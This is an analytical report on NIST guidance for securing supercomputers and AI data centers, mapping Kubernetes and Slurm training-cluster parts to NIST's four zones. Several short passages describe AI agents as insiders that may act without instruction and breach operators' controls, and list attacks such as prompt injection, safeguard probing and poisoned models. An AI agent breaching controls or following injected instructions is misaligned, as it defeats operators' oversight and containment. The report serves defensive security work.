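The overlay also makes two smaller concessions to protect running work. AC-8 requires a notice about the terms of use when someone logs in. Centers may drop it everywhere except in the access zone, because the text ends up in the output of jobs and users have to remove it. Under SI-2, which covers fixing flaws, the overlay accepts that a job may run past the organization's deadline for installing a patch, and that patches may have to wait for the vendor. It calls for "special handling" in these cases but doesn't describe the handling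 or set a maximum delay, so a center like Bath's, which updated its cluster once a year, couldn't tell from this guidance whether that was often enough.

### Unencrypted traffic inside the perimeter

SC-8 requires protecting data in transit, and SC-8(1) requires encrypting it. Guo and colleagues keep both requirements in full for connections from outside, including those from the organization's own office network. For traffic inside the supercomputer, they accept that encryption "may not be practical at this time", so centers may instead use private networks whose addresses cannot be reached from elsewhere. Their example is the traffic of the Message Passing Interface, the standard that processes in a parallel program use to exchange data. They expect that better hardware and software may later make internal encryption feasible.

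The reason is speed. The nodes in the weather simulation exchange data at every time step, so a small encryption delay would recur thousands of times. A private network is a reasonable substitute for encryption against eavesdroppers elsewhere on campus, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who already controls a node on that network.

CA-9 requires an organization to authorize and document its internal connections. This would be burdensome in a cluster, because 64 nodes can form 2,016 pairs and a new job may use a different set of nodes. The overlay avoids this paperwork by treating all four zones as one component and allowing a job's processes to connect freely within the computing zone.

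Under AC-4, which covers information flow, users' connections from external systems should all pass through the access zone. But firewalls and intrusion detection can slow large transfers, so a center may inspect a copy of the traffic and let the original pass unimpeded. Inspecting a copy can raise an alarm but can't stop the first harmful packets from arriving. Under SI-4, which covers monitoring, Guo and colleagues add that flows into and out of the access zone can overwhelm the tools that ordinary companies use.

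### Scans, integrity checks and logs

The draft overlay discourages periodic malware scans because the storage is large and many nodes might end up scanning the same shared files. Its discussion of SI-3 recommends scanning programs as they run. It also relies on users' own computers having malware protection, which it says organizational policies require. That may be true at a national laboratory that issues laptops to its staff, but it is a weak assumption for a center with users from dozens of institutions.

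Vulnerability scanning is easier to reduce safely. RA-5 calls for regular scans for known flaws, and when a thousand nodes are identical, scanning one may be enough. If the nodes have no disks, a center can scan the single operating system image they all load. This finds an outdated program as well as a thousand scans would, but it would miss a change an intruder made to one running node.

SI-7 is meant to find such changes by requiring checks for tampering with software, firmware and information. The overlay applies the control only to system software, firmware and system information, not to whatever users install or manage themselves. Guo and colleagues explain that parallel file systems hold too much data and software to check in full regularly. Roughly, the center checks the programs in the default path, the list of directories the system searches when someone types a program's name.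 These programs are available to everyone. The center need not check a researcher's own programs, which usually sit elsewhere.

The control is still useful despite this limit. An integrity check could have exposed the 2020 intruders' tampering with the SSH programs, which are system software. But a change to a researcher's own simulation code could go unnoticed, even if it made the program steal data the next time it ran.

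When a job runs on many nodes, each may log the same event, and the volume of logs can slow the machine. Under AU-2, centers should remove duplicates and may record fewer kinds of events where the risk is tolerable. Logging priorities come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guidance on a 2021 White House memorandum about federal logging. The management zone comes first and the access zone second. AU-2 ranks data storage and computing joint last, while AU-3, which covers the detail in each record, ranks computing last.

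The overlay places some limits on these savings. Under AC-6(9), it warns that cutting records of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting others, which fits the history of break-ins in which intruders became root. Under AU-4, it recommends a central logging service. Nodes without disks have nowhere to keep their records if that service fails, so under AU-5 the overlay calls for a quick response to any failure.

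Under this ranking, the computing zone has the least detailed records, even though users run their own programs there, traffic may go unencrypted, and jobs run without repeated logins. An investigator may therefore have trouble reconstructing what an intruder did in that zone. The overlay's approach makes sense if the perimeter and the management zone stay secure, but it becomes risky once an intruder has root access inside the cluster.

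### Programs that users write themselves

CM-7 restricts a system to the functions it needs, and its extension CM-7(5) covers approved software. Guo had called CM-7(5) impossible to meet because users keep changing their programs. The overlay therefore lets centers allow self-developed software in the access and computing zones if the machine's mission requires it.

In exchange, Guo and colleagues say that users should run their programs without special privileges and that centers should consider separating projects from one another. User isolation should limit the harm that a bad program can do and keep it away from the management and data storage zones. Under CM-11, users should install software in their own space and control who else may use it. They should keep it out of the default path, where everyone else on the system might run it, unless it meets the organization's policies. The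 concession covers only programs that need no special privileges and serve a limited group. Under SI-10, users should also follow secure coding practices, such as checking a program's input, but Guo and colleagues don't explain how a center would verify this in thousands of private programs.

This seems the best justified of the relaxations. A supercomputer that ran only approved programs would be useless to many of its users, and the substitute measures address what a program can reach, which is the actual danger.

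The dismissal of SC-18, the control on mobile code, is less convincing, because SP 800-223 itself places web portals in the access zone and lists code injection among the threats to them. Mobile code is code that a system sends to another machine to run there, such as the JavaScript in a web page. Guo and colleagues write that it is "usually not found in HPC environments", but a center with a web portal should probably keep the control.

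### Backups, spare machines and emergency power

CP-9 requires backups, but according to the overlay, a supercomputer may have too much data to copy. Many systems have "scratch" storage, a temporary area that the center explicitly does not back up. Configuration data and critical project data take priority, so that the center can get the machine working again. CP-6 covers keeping copies at another site, for example of users' home directories and configuration files. It also calls for telling users clearly which data have a second copy.

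Besides volume, Guo and colleagues give another reason in their discussion of CP-1, on contingency planning, which is that intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". A center can reload the input from its original source and train users to archive finished results promptly. This is sensible for a weather simulation's scratch files, but less clearly so for a checkpoint of a large AI model.

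A center may be unable to pay for a second supercomputer, so CP-7 suggests an agreement to continue work at a similar institution or on a cloud service. This is the draft's only mention of the cloud. PE-11 lets centers go without emergency power for the computing zone, which draws so much electricity that a backup supply would be a large investment. If a power cut interrupts a job, the center loses computing time but can restart the job and still get correct results.

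### Systems with several tenants

The overlay's concessions are based partly on the assumption that all users belong to one community and answer to one operator. Guo and colleagues accept that a multi-tenant system may need its own overlay and suggest developing it from SP 800-234, but they don't list which controls it should change.

A private network is a poor substitute for encryption if competitors share it. The guidance on accelerators covers users who take turns on a device, but Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centers may divide a single accelerator among several workloads. The assumption that laptops are protected also fails if each tenant manages its own. Operators who see such problems need not wait for NIST, because the guidance on PL-11, the tailoring control, allows them to adapt the overlay further to their own requirements.

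## How does NIST's 2026 draft adapt the zones to AI data centers?

The overlay leaves systems with several tenants to a future document, but in SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson treat them as the normal case. They keep the four zones, explain what AI work changes in each, list threats and challenges under 14 headings, and propose measures under six.

The agenda for NIST's online workshop in July 2026 suggests how the two authors divided the work. NIST scheduled Guo to present the analysis of the computing environment, five days before the draft came out, and Tomlinson to present a security framework for AI data centers as a whole. The draft covers only Guo's subject, and both authors expect the guidelines developed from it to become part of the larger framework.

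AI data centers mainly train models and run inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. The draft covers both, and many of its changes to the zones come from inference.

### A gateway in the access zone

The access zone of a supercomputer admits people who have accounts, but in an AI data center it also has to admit requests from customers' software, perhaps thousands at a time. Guo and Tomlinson therefore add an AI gateway, a single entry point that passes each request to a suitable server. The gateway counts the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that each customer uses and limits how fast customers can send requests. It also filters prompts and answers for sensitive or forbidden content. Operators often have to log the prompts and answers for security and audits.

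Guo and Tomlinson allow that the gateway may operate in the computing zone instead of the access zone, for example to serve AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. The draft calls the gateway a critical chokepoint wherever it is, but doesn't make clear which zone's rules apply when an operator puts it among the compute nodes.

Data transfer nodes also become busier. They bring in training data from outside storage, sometimes as a continuous stream, and send data out. Guo and Tomlinson say monitoring and logging are essential on these nodes, and that some high-security centers can limit the rate at which data enter or leave.

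They give that last idea one sentence and no figures, but some arithmetic shows why it matters. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30 text answers a second, at four kilobytes each, which is enough for a small group of researchers but not for a popular chatbot. A strict limit on outgoing data is therefore much easier to impose on a site that only trains models. Incoming data need a separate and much higher limit, because training sets can run to many terabytes.

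### More monitoring, denser hardware and a different kind of storage

Guo and Tomlinson write that the management zone "operates similarly to that of an HPC cluster". The main change is more monitoring, typically by a security operations center, a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. They attribute this to more varied users, more data exchange with outsiders and stricter regulation. They do not discuss who may create machines or change permissions through a cloud provider's control plane, which is where a rented cluster differs most from a laboratory's supercomputer.

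In the computing zone, very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join the racks. The accelerators listed in the draft include GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units and Amazon's Trainium chips. High-bandwidth memory in the same package as the accelerator holds weights, gradients and training data during a run. Drivers, such as Nvidia's CUDA, and libraries for building and training models, such as PyTorch, run on top of the hardware.

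Much of this describes the engineering without drawing a security conclusion. For instance, Guo and Tomlinson explain lower-precision arithmetic but don't say how it affects attackers or defenders. Their account of high-bandwidth memory is more useful because it identifies where the most valuable data are while a model trains.

The data storage zone changes more fundamentally. Guo and Tomlinson make object storage its backbone because it can hold large amounts of video, text and images fairly cheaply and serve many readers at once. Each object has descriptive metadata and a unique identifier. The draft describes only two basic operations, PUT to store an object and GET to fetch it, though commercial services offer others, including deletion. Faster layers, including local disks and parallel file systems, supplement the object store.

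The storage also has to serve different workloads. Training reads large batches and frequently writes checkpoints, while inference produces many small reads. Some AI services look up facts in a company's documents or live databases before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Data therefore moves between the storage zone and outside systems far more often than in the weather simulation.

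### Tenants, owners and operators

Some of the "novel threats" that Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centers introduce are familiar. Guo and colleagues had already warned in SP 800-223 about programs escaping from containers, data left in memory, side channels, insiders and the supply chain. These threats matter more in an AI data center because the people sharing the hardware may be competitors, and what they could steal may be worth far more than a simulation.

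Virtual environments are one example. An operator may divide its hardware into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and are kept apart by a program called a hypervisor, and run containers inside them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker might break out into the host or exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. They add that attackers could use "orchestration APIs", the interfaces through which software such as Kubernetes receives commands, to intercept training data or alter weights. That half-sentence is the closest the draft comes to addressing Kubernetes clusters.

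Sharing also allows subtler harm, such as one tenant's work slowing another's by using up the network or storage. Guo and Tomlinson also mention power and thermal attacks but don't describe any. Presumably a tenant could run a workload meant to make the power draw swing sharply or the machines overheat.

NIST's 2026 draft uses Nvidia's phrase "Trust Dilemma" for a conflict among three parties. Suppose a hospital sends patients' notes to a model that one company owns and another hosts. The hospital wants neither company to read the notes. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the hospital and the host, and the host has to protect its machines from code supplied by either of them. In training, however, the customer usually owns the model, so the conflict is often only between the customer and the host.

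Guo and Tomlinson cite research showing that Rowhammer attacks work on GPUs. In these attacks, a program accesses rows of memory cells so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. On a GPU, the flipped bits can corrupt a model's weights and make it much less accurate, even if the attacker has no permission to write to them.

### Firmware and management controllers

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small controller that lets administrators restart a frozen server, change its startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several ways to attack BMCs, including insecure APIs that gave full remote access and flaws that let an intruder move from the controller to the server.

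Guo and Tomlinson pay similar attention to UEFI, the firmware that starts a server before its operating system loads. Malicious code planted in the motherboard's flash memory can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. They say an attacker could plant it through a successful attack on the BMC or through "bare metal as a service", in which a customer rents a whole physical server with full access to it.

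The second route is more specific to the cloud. A laboratory rarely gives a researcher full control of a compute node, but a cloud provider may give a customer that control and then rent the same server to someone else. The usual cleanup between customers, wiping the disks and reinstalling the software, would leave malicious firmware in place. Guo and colleagues had suggested validating firmware between jobs as one of several cleaning steps, and this seems nearly essential on rented servers.

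### AI agents as insiders

In one sentence of the draft, Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI agents count as insiders too because they act autonomously. The comparison is reasonable because an agent that runs code for its operator holds valid credentials and works inside the perimeter. But the draft doesn't specify what an operator should do differently for an agent than for an employee.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA gave more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. Here "super intelligence" means AI. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to change the term in September, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order probably also explains the document's new name for Tomlinson's center, the Center for Advancing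 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The practices concern agents that take significant actions without instruction and breach the operator's controls. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude cases in which an attacker directed the agent. Operators should watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence and stop the activity, then verify and strengthen the containment before the agent resumes. The practices are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. For a training cluster, they fill much of the gap that the July draft leaves on this subject.

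### Training across sites

A company may spread a training run over several data centers because one site can't supply enough power, space or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant sites with its own fiber-optic cables. They warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such links or insert themselves between the two ends.

The draft's claim that joining data centers "requires exposing internal networks to public infrastructure" is slightly inconsistent with its reasoning elsewhere, because Microsoft uses dedicated cables. A private cable can still be tapped along hundreds of miles of countryside, so the threat is real, but it differs from the threat to traffic on the public internet.

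The link also creates a problem for the zone model, which the draft does not address. It carries gradients between accelerators, like the network inside the computing zone, but it leaves the building. The overlay allows unencrypted traffic inside a supercomputer but requires encryption for outside connections. An operator would have to decide which rule applies, and encryption seems the safer choice.

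### Silent data corruption

Some accelerators and processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, usually because a defective chip passed the manufacturer's tests. Guo and Tomlinson call this silent data corruption. In training, the all-reduce averages gradients across GPUs, so if one of N GPUs computes a gradient that is wrong by e, the average is wrong by e/N and every copy of the model takes the same faulty step.

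In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a small error has almost no effect. But these chips store each number partly as an exponent, and a single wrong bit in the exponent can multiply the number by as much as 2¹²⁸ in some formats. An error that large would probably crash the run or be noticed immediately. Medium-sized errors are harder to catch and could degrade a model over weeks.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, and cite Google as a company that combines all three. Silent corruption can occur without an attacker, so it is mainly a reliability problem. It belongs in a security analysis partly because deliberate tampering, such as a Rowhammer attack, could look much the same to the operator.

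### Attacks through prompts and data

Other attackers need no access to the machines and simply send requests to a model. Guo and Tomlinson describe four such attacks:

- In distillation, the attacker collects a model's answers to a huge number of prompts and trains a cheaper imitation on them.
- In ontology discovery, repeated queries reveal which categories and capabilities the model has.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker varies the input and watches the output to find ways around the safeguards.
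- In prompt injection, malicious text overrides the instructions the model was given.

A flood of requests that each need a lot of computation can also make the service unusable.

These attacks mostly target deployed models. A cluster that only trains models receives few outside prompts, although one that also tests agents may receive some. NIST (2026) later covered the subject in a separate document, a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning released in November. It focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

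Training is more exposed to poisoned data and software. According to Guo and Tomlinson, developers turn to datasets and models made by others because training data is scarce and training is expensive, and an attacker may have altered what they use. They cite a malicious package called torchtriton, which got into the software PyTorch depended on in December 2022. In 2024, Guo and colleagues had worried about researchers downloading bad code, but an AI developer may also download a finished model, whose behavior is much harder to inspect than a program's.

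The draft's remaining entries are broader and include privacy law and the speed of attacks. Privacy law is a concern because an operator may be unable to prove that a model has not memorized personal data. On speed, Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has decreased "by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they give no unit, so the figure can't be interpreted.

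### The proposed measures

The first of the six groups of measures covers the access zone. Operators should secure the AI gateway against the usual weaknesses of web APIs, such as poor authentication, forgotten interfaces and bad configuration. Guo and Tomlinson argue that ordinary permission checks are often inadequate for AI because prompts are longer and more general than normal API requests. They suggest using an AI model to examine prompts before they reach the main model. As a first step, operators should log every query with its response so that they can detect a distillation attack made up of individually legitimate questions. The gateway also needs enough capacity to withstand heavy traffic.

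The second group is about monitoring. Operators should keep a history of who used which data and which version of a model, to trace origins, notice anomalies and satisfy auditors. They should also watch how processes communicate within the cluster. The overlay ranks the computing zone at or near the bottom for logging, because logs can slow the machine. Guo and Tomlinson want much more, including automated real-time logging wherever anyone touches data, but they concede that this is hard to do without losing speed and offer no method.

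The fourth group covers human approval. Someone should check permissions and versions before an operator puts a model into service, and the data center should have a technical mechanism that blocks critical actions until a person approves them. The draft's only example of such an action is releasing an unapproved model. In a training cluster, the same mechanism could cover exporting weights or granting administrator rights, but Guo and Tomlinson don't propose either use.

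The fifth group helps long runs survive faults through spare hardware, monitoring and checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson also describe dynamic replay. If a node fails in the middle of a training step, the surviving nodes recompute only what was lost, such as a few small batches of examples, instead of returning to the last checkpoint. This saves hours of work, but it protects mainly against breakdowns and does little about theft.

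Under the last heading, Guo and Tomlinson recommend designing security and verification into a data center from the start, with continuous results that can reassure users and others. Outside these six groups, they call for protecting regulated data with end-to-end encryption, strict identity management and sometimes an air gap (physical separation from outside networks). An air-gapped site can train a model but can't offer it to the public through a gateway, which is another example of how training and inference need different protection.

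### Zero trust meets the overlay

The third group of measures departs furthest from the older documents. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, with continuous checks on every user, device, application and workflow. The Isambard-AI team had also adopted zero trust. The advice is relevant to the 2020 break-ins, in which the intruders used valid credentials.

But it is hard to reconcile with the overlay NIST intends to build on. The overlay doesn't require a second authentication factor for connections between nodes or further authentication for users' file requests, and it allows unencrypted traffic on private networks. Guo and Tomlinson mention none of these exceptions. A training job can't stop to authenticate every exchange of gradients, so an operator might check the job and its nodes once at the start and then let them communicate freely. It is unclear whether NIST would count that as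 zero trust.

The draft also overstates what zero trust can do when it says that zero trust "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself", even after one component is compromised. Whether it does depends on the component. A node that is training the model legitimately needs the weights, so the system would authorize its requests even if the node were compromised.

Guo and Tomlinson pair zero trust with two kinds of hardware protection. A hardware root of trust is an unalterable component that checks software before it runs. In a typical design, it verifies the firmware, which then verifies the operating system, so tampered startup code can be detected. Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected part of the hardware, where encryption hides its data from the operating system and the data center's staff.

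Confidential computing protects data in memory, which the file encryption in SP 800-223 does not. It also gives the customer in the trust dilemma stronger assurance than the provider's promise. Guo and Tomlinson say that these tools can balance security with performance, but they give no measurements of how much either tool would slow a large training run.

### How far the draft gets

The main limitation of SP 800-239 is that, as a gap analysis, it cites no individual control from the overlay. Its publication page lists the control families it covers as "None selected". A reader can learn that multi-tenancy is dangerous but not which of the overlay's 60 tailored controls it undermines. SP 800-239 also offers no specific remedy for several threats. For example, Guo and Tomlinson warn about leftover data in accelerator memory but propose no rule for clearing it, although the overlay already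 has one.

Kubernetes gets even less attention. Guo and Tomlinson name it twice, once as an increasingly popular way to manage containers and once as an example of cloud technology. They do not discuss its API server or how its permissions should follow the zones.

Combining training with inference makes the draft broader but less precise. The Foundation for American Innovation's February 2026 gap analysis considers only data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. This narrower scope lets it concentrate on checkpoints, which are portable copies of a model, and on the management systems through which one compromise can spread across a cluster. It advises operators to treat those systems as their most sensitive network. But it excludes the shared hardware that NIST covers, so neither document fully describes a rented training cluster.

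The draft's scope is blurred because Guo and Tomlinson leave personnel and the supply chain to a related initiative but still list insiders and supply chain attacks as threats. According to NIST's announcement, *Securing AI Data Center*, the July workshop covered the excluded topics. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers systems that control physical equipment, including building automation. The notice doesn't connect the revision to SP 800-239, so it may not be the promised companion.

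### The response so far

A week after the draft came out, the law firm Wiley Rein published *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The firm noted that the draft is voluntary for private companies but predicted that a final version could be included in federal contracts, as SP 800-53 had been. It added that most of the measures fall on data center operators, even though tenants and model owners share the risk. Wiley Rein helps companies write comments to NIST, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the draft's importance.

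Its second point is well founded, because Guo and Tomlinson explain what each party wants protected but never say who is responsible for what, and without that a cloud customer can't tell which measures to carry out. The prediction about contracts applies better to the guidelines NIST plans to write next than to this draft, which has no numbered requirements for a contract to cite.

By early December, more than two months after the comment period closed, NIST did not appear to have published the comments or a revised version. The comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so the views of cloud providers and AI companies may still become public.

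## Where do the parts of a cloud Kubernetes training cluster fall in the four zones?

Guo and Tomlinson don't assign the parts of a Kubernetes cluster to zones, so an operator has to do so by comparing what each part does with the zone descriptions in SP 800-223. The result depends on how the cluster is built, and several companies now build clusters that run Slurm and Kubernetes together.

### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

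Kubernetes has become the usual way to manage large numbers of GPU machines, but many research teams have years of Slurm scripts and queueing rules that they don't want to give up. Nvidia's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes Slinky, an open-source project that lets teams use both by running each part of Slurm as a pod on Kubernetes. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine, made up of one or more containers that share a network address. Slinky was developed by SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. Nvidia, which now owns SchedMD, uses Slinky on clusters with more than 8,000 GPUs and found that the GPUs communicated as fast as they do under ordinary Slurm.

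Kubernetes manages the pods, while Slurm decides whose job runs next and on which pods. Kubernetes takes no part in scheduling the jobs (SchedMD, 2025). Each GPU machine runs one worker pod, so a researcher who asks Slurm for 64 nodes gets 64 pods on 64 machines.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, has its own version, called SUNK. According to *About SUNK*, other Kubernetes programs, such as inference services, can share the GPU machines with Slurm jobs.

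Some teams don't use Slurm. On HyperPod, Amazon's service for training large models, researchers can submit containers directly to EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, and administrators can manage the cluster through it too. AWS's *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Amazon EKS* advises customers to give each user of the Kubernetes API server as few privileges as possible.

Kubernetes runs on the provider's machines, and CoreWeave runs it directly on physical servers. Each server contains a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and copy of Linux. CoreWeave uses the DPU to start the server over the network and to enforce firewall rules, independently of the server's main operating system.

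### From a laptop to a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher at a small AI company wants to train a language model on 64 rented machines with eight GPUs each, and the company runs Slurm on Kubernetes.

An engineer sets up the cluster before the researcher logs in, and can do it all from a laptop. The engineer first sends requests to the provider's control plane to create a private network, a Kubernetes cluster, the GPU machines, a parallel file system and a bucket, which is a named collection of objects in object storage. AWS's *Terraform Deployment for SageMaker HyperPod* lists similar parts, along with the roles that determine what each part may do. The engineer then sends the Kubernetes API server a description of the Slurm cluster the company wants, and a program called an operator creates the pods to match.

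The researcher signs in through the company's single sign-on and connects by SSH to a login pod. In the design in AWS's *Running Slurm on Amazon EKS with Slinky*, the connection passes through a load balancer, which forwards outside connections to the pod. CoreWeave can automatically copy staff user names, SSH keys and Slurm accounts from the company's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts.

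The researcher submits a script from the login pod. A controller pod queues it and, when 64 workers are free, starts the training program on each of them. The program needs PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries, which the company has packaged in a container image. Each machine downloaded that image from a registry, a storage service for container images, when Kubernetes started its worker pod. Nvidia's driver and a small program called a device plugin make the GPUs available to the pod.

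The 512 GPUs read training data from the parallel file system and exchange gradients over the fast network. On some newer Nvidia systems, NVLink connects GPUs in different machines. Kubernetes software manages the group of machines that can share memory this way, and Nvidia has it add and remove machines automatically as they join or leave the cluster.

The program periodically writes a checkpoint to the parallel file system, and a background process copies it to the bucket, where it survives even if someone deletes the file system. To write to the bucket, that process needs a credential, often a temporary one, that the cloud's permission service accepts.

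In the weather simulation, the login node, the scheduler and the compute nodes were separate machines in separate zones. In the cloud training cluster they are pods in a single Kubernetes cluster, and anyone with enough permissions on the API server can replace any of them. Unless an engineer sets rules against it, Kubernetes may put the login pod on the same machine as the controller, where they would share a kernel. In AWS's *Slinky Slurm*, a guide to building such a cluster, Slurm's core components run on ordinary machines, away from the GPU workers. This separation protects the controller from training jobs but not necessarily from people on the login pod.

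### Placing the parts

The table below assigns 13 parts to zones according to the work they do. "Several" marks a part whose work NIST divides among zones. "Outside" marks a part that the engineers who run the cluster don't control.

| Part | What it does | Zones by function | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sign-on | Confirms people's identities, usually for the whole company | Access, management | Outside |
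| Notebook server | Lets researchers run code from a web page, often on a GPU | Access, computing | Several |
| Kubernetes API server and its database | Accepts requests to the cluster and records its state | Access, management | Several |
| Node agent | Starts the containers assigned to a machine | Management, computing | Several |
| GPU device software | Operates the GPUs and makes them available to pods | Management, computing | Several |
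| Image registry | Stores container images | Management, data storage | Several |
| Cloud permission service | Determines who may use or change each cloud resource | All four | Several |
| Secrets store | Holds passwords and keys for people and programs | Access, management, computing | Several |
| Training containers | Run the training program | Computing | One |
| Network fabric manager | Configures the fast network | Management | Outside |
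| Parallel file system | Holds files that jobs are using | Data storage | One |
| Bucket | Holds datasets and saved checkpoints | Data storage | One |
| Hardware management controller | Restarts a server and installs firmware | Management | Outside |

Only three of the 13 parts fit neatly into one zone, but that count overstates the problem, because the node agent and the GPU software straddle zones in much the same way on a supercomputer. A supercomputer's compute nodes also run an agent that receives instructions from the scheduler, and the management zone controls the software installed on them.

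The Kubernetes API server is harder to place because it can belong to two zones. Guo and colleagues put both Slurm and Kubernetes in the management zone, even though ordinary users send them requests. This works for Slurm because researchers can do little more with it than submit jobs. The Kubernetes API server also accepts requests to change permissions, network rules and stored passwords. If a team doesn't use Slurm, researchers may connect to the API server directly from their laptops, which makes it part of the access zone too.

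Running Slurm on top of Kubernetes makes the cluster fit the four zones better, because researchers can work from the login pod without a Kubernetes account and the company can reserve the API server for engineers. That benefit disappears if the company also gives researchers Kubernetes accounts for other work, such as running inference.

A notebook server is hard to place because its web page belongs in the access zone, while the researcher's code may run on a compute node. On Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer built around NIST's zones, the program that starts notebooks runs on the login nodes. According to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, these nodes have no direct connection to the internet, and users reach their notebooks through a tunnel from a public cloud.

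The image registry most closely matches the store of operating system images that SP 800-223 places in the management zone. A registry may hold images that researchers built as well as those that engineers approved. Guo and colleagues warn that images for diskless nodes may contain SSH keys and need protection from unauthorized readers, and the same precaution makes sense for container images.

In a laboratory's supercomputer, most of the parts marked "outside" would be in the management zone. On rented hardware, the management zone still exists, but the provider keeps those parts of it.

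The fabric manager is harder to place than the hardware controller. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Crusoe, another GPU cloud company, assigns the InfiniBand network to the provider. But in Nvidia's clusters, the software that groups machines for NVLink runs in Kubernetes, and a customer who runs that software controls part of the fast network's configuration.

### What NIST's appendix covers

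SP 800-223's appendix on variant designs distinguishes containerized software, where users run their programs in containers on an otherwise traditional supercomputer, from a containerized environment, where the parts of the supercomputer themselves run as containers. Slurm on Kubernetes is a containerized environment because its scheduler, login service and workers all run as pods.

For these environments, the appendix mostly repeats its advice on virtual machines, including the warning about unprotected APIs. Guo and colleagues also see advantages. Operators can enforce their settings automatically, and a software-defined network can isolate each multi-node job from the others. Traditional supercomputers, where all the compute nodes may share one network, rarely separate jobs this finely.

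They advise placing a cloud system's zones in virtual private clouds, which are private networks that a provider creates in software, and allowing only the interactions each layer needs. A company that connects the cloud to its own machines should use a dedicated or encrypted link.

This advice is reasonable for the parts that have an address in the customer's network, but less useful for a permission service or a managed API server, which the customer uses but doesn't host. In AWS's standard network for HyperPod with EKS, for instance, AWS places only network interfaces in the customer's private subnets, and these connect to a control plane that runs elsewhere. Guo and colleagues restrict access to the scheduler to nodes within the system's perimeter. A customer can approximate this by limiting which addresses may connect to the API server, but the provider still hosts the server.

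### Who is responsible for which part

In SP 800-223's example of shared responsibility, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the startup process until the customer's operating system image takes over. The customer secures the operating system and everything that runs on it. Guo and colleagues add that the division varies by provider and service.

The example describes renting a bare machine, but the provider usually does more on a managed Kubernetes cluster. With EKS, AWS runs the control plane's machines and etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores the cluster's state. The customer remains largely responsible for permissions, pods and network security. AWS says it also configures and patches the worker machines if the customer chooses EKS Auto Mode.

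Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility* describes a similar arrangement for its Kubernetes service. Google runs the API server, etcd and the scheduler on its own virtual machines, and it configures the audit logs. Each virtual machine serves only one customer, which removes one danger of multi-tenancy.

CoreWeave takes responsibility for more of the stack than the provider in SP 800-223's example. According to CoreWeave, it is responsible for everything up to a working machine with GPUs, drivers and fast networking, and the customer is responsible for everything it schedules on that machine. On such a cluster, the provider supplies the operating system image, which Guo and colleagues assumed would come from the customer.

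The provider can also take over responsibility for Slurm. CoreWeave offers a standard mode, in which the customer installs and upgrades Slurm, and a self-service mode, recommended for new clusters, in which CoreWeave operates the Slurm cluster. In self-service mode, CoreWeave therefore runs the controller, which is the central server of the management zone in SP 800-223. Researchers still log in and submit jobs the same way.

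A customer may also divide duties within its organization. AWS's *The plumbing* advises HPC teams to build on accounts that their central IT department manages. In its example, security monitoring and logs are in one group of accounts, the user directory and shared network are in another, and the clusters are in a third. A company that follows this advice separates its audit records from the engineers who run the training cluster, which makes it harder for someone using one compromised account to erase evidence. The cluster team, central IT and the provider may then all administer parts of a single management zone.

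An operator could add a column to a table like the one above showing whether the provider or the customer is responsible for each part. Otherwise, each may assume that the other is checking it. For example, CoreWeave maintains the GPU driver for its customers, but a customer renting plain virtual machines would have to update it.

### Amazon's template

AWS has made the most direct attempt to build NIST's zones in a cloud. In a November 2024 blog post, it offered six templates that its CloudFormation service uses to create cloud resources. Two set up the network and the rules for connections. The other four optionally set up storage, a database for Slurm's accounting records, a user directory and the cluster itself.

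The network template creates a private network with a subnet, or range of addresses, for each zone. The access subnet is public and the other three are private, as AWS explains in its guide to the templates. Security groups, which list the connections a machine will accept, control traffic between the machines. They permit the traffic Slurm needs between nodes, and SSH connections to the login node and the head node, which runs Slurm's controller. Administrators connect from the management subnet.

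The cluster template puts nearly everything where a user of a university supercomputer would expect it. The login node is in the access subnet, and the head node is in the management subnet. The compute subnet has one queue of ordinary machines and one of machines with GPUs. Storage consists of a shared file system, a faster Lustre parallel file system for temporary files, and two buckets, one for campaign storage and one for archives.

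The template is less useful for a cluster like the language-model researcher's because it deploys Slurm directly on virtual machines, without Kubernetes, so it doesn't show where to put an API server, a node agent or an image registry. AWS suggests two kinds of hardware isolation for the computing zone, Nitro Enclaves and machines with its Graviton processors, but neither protects a model while it is in GPU memory.

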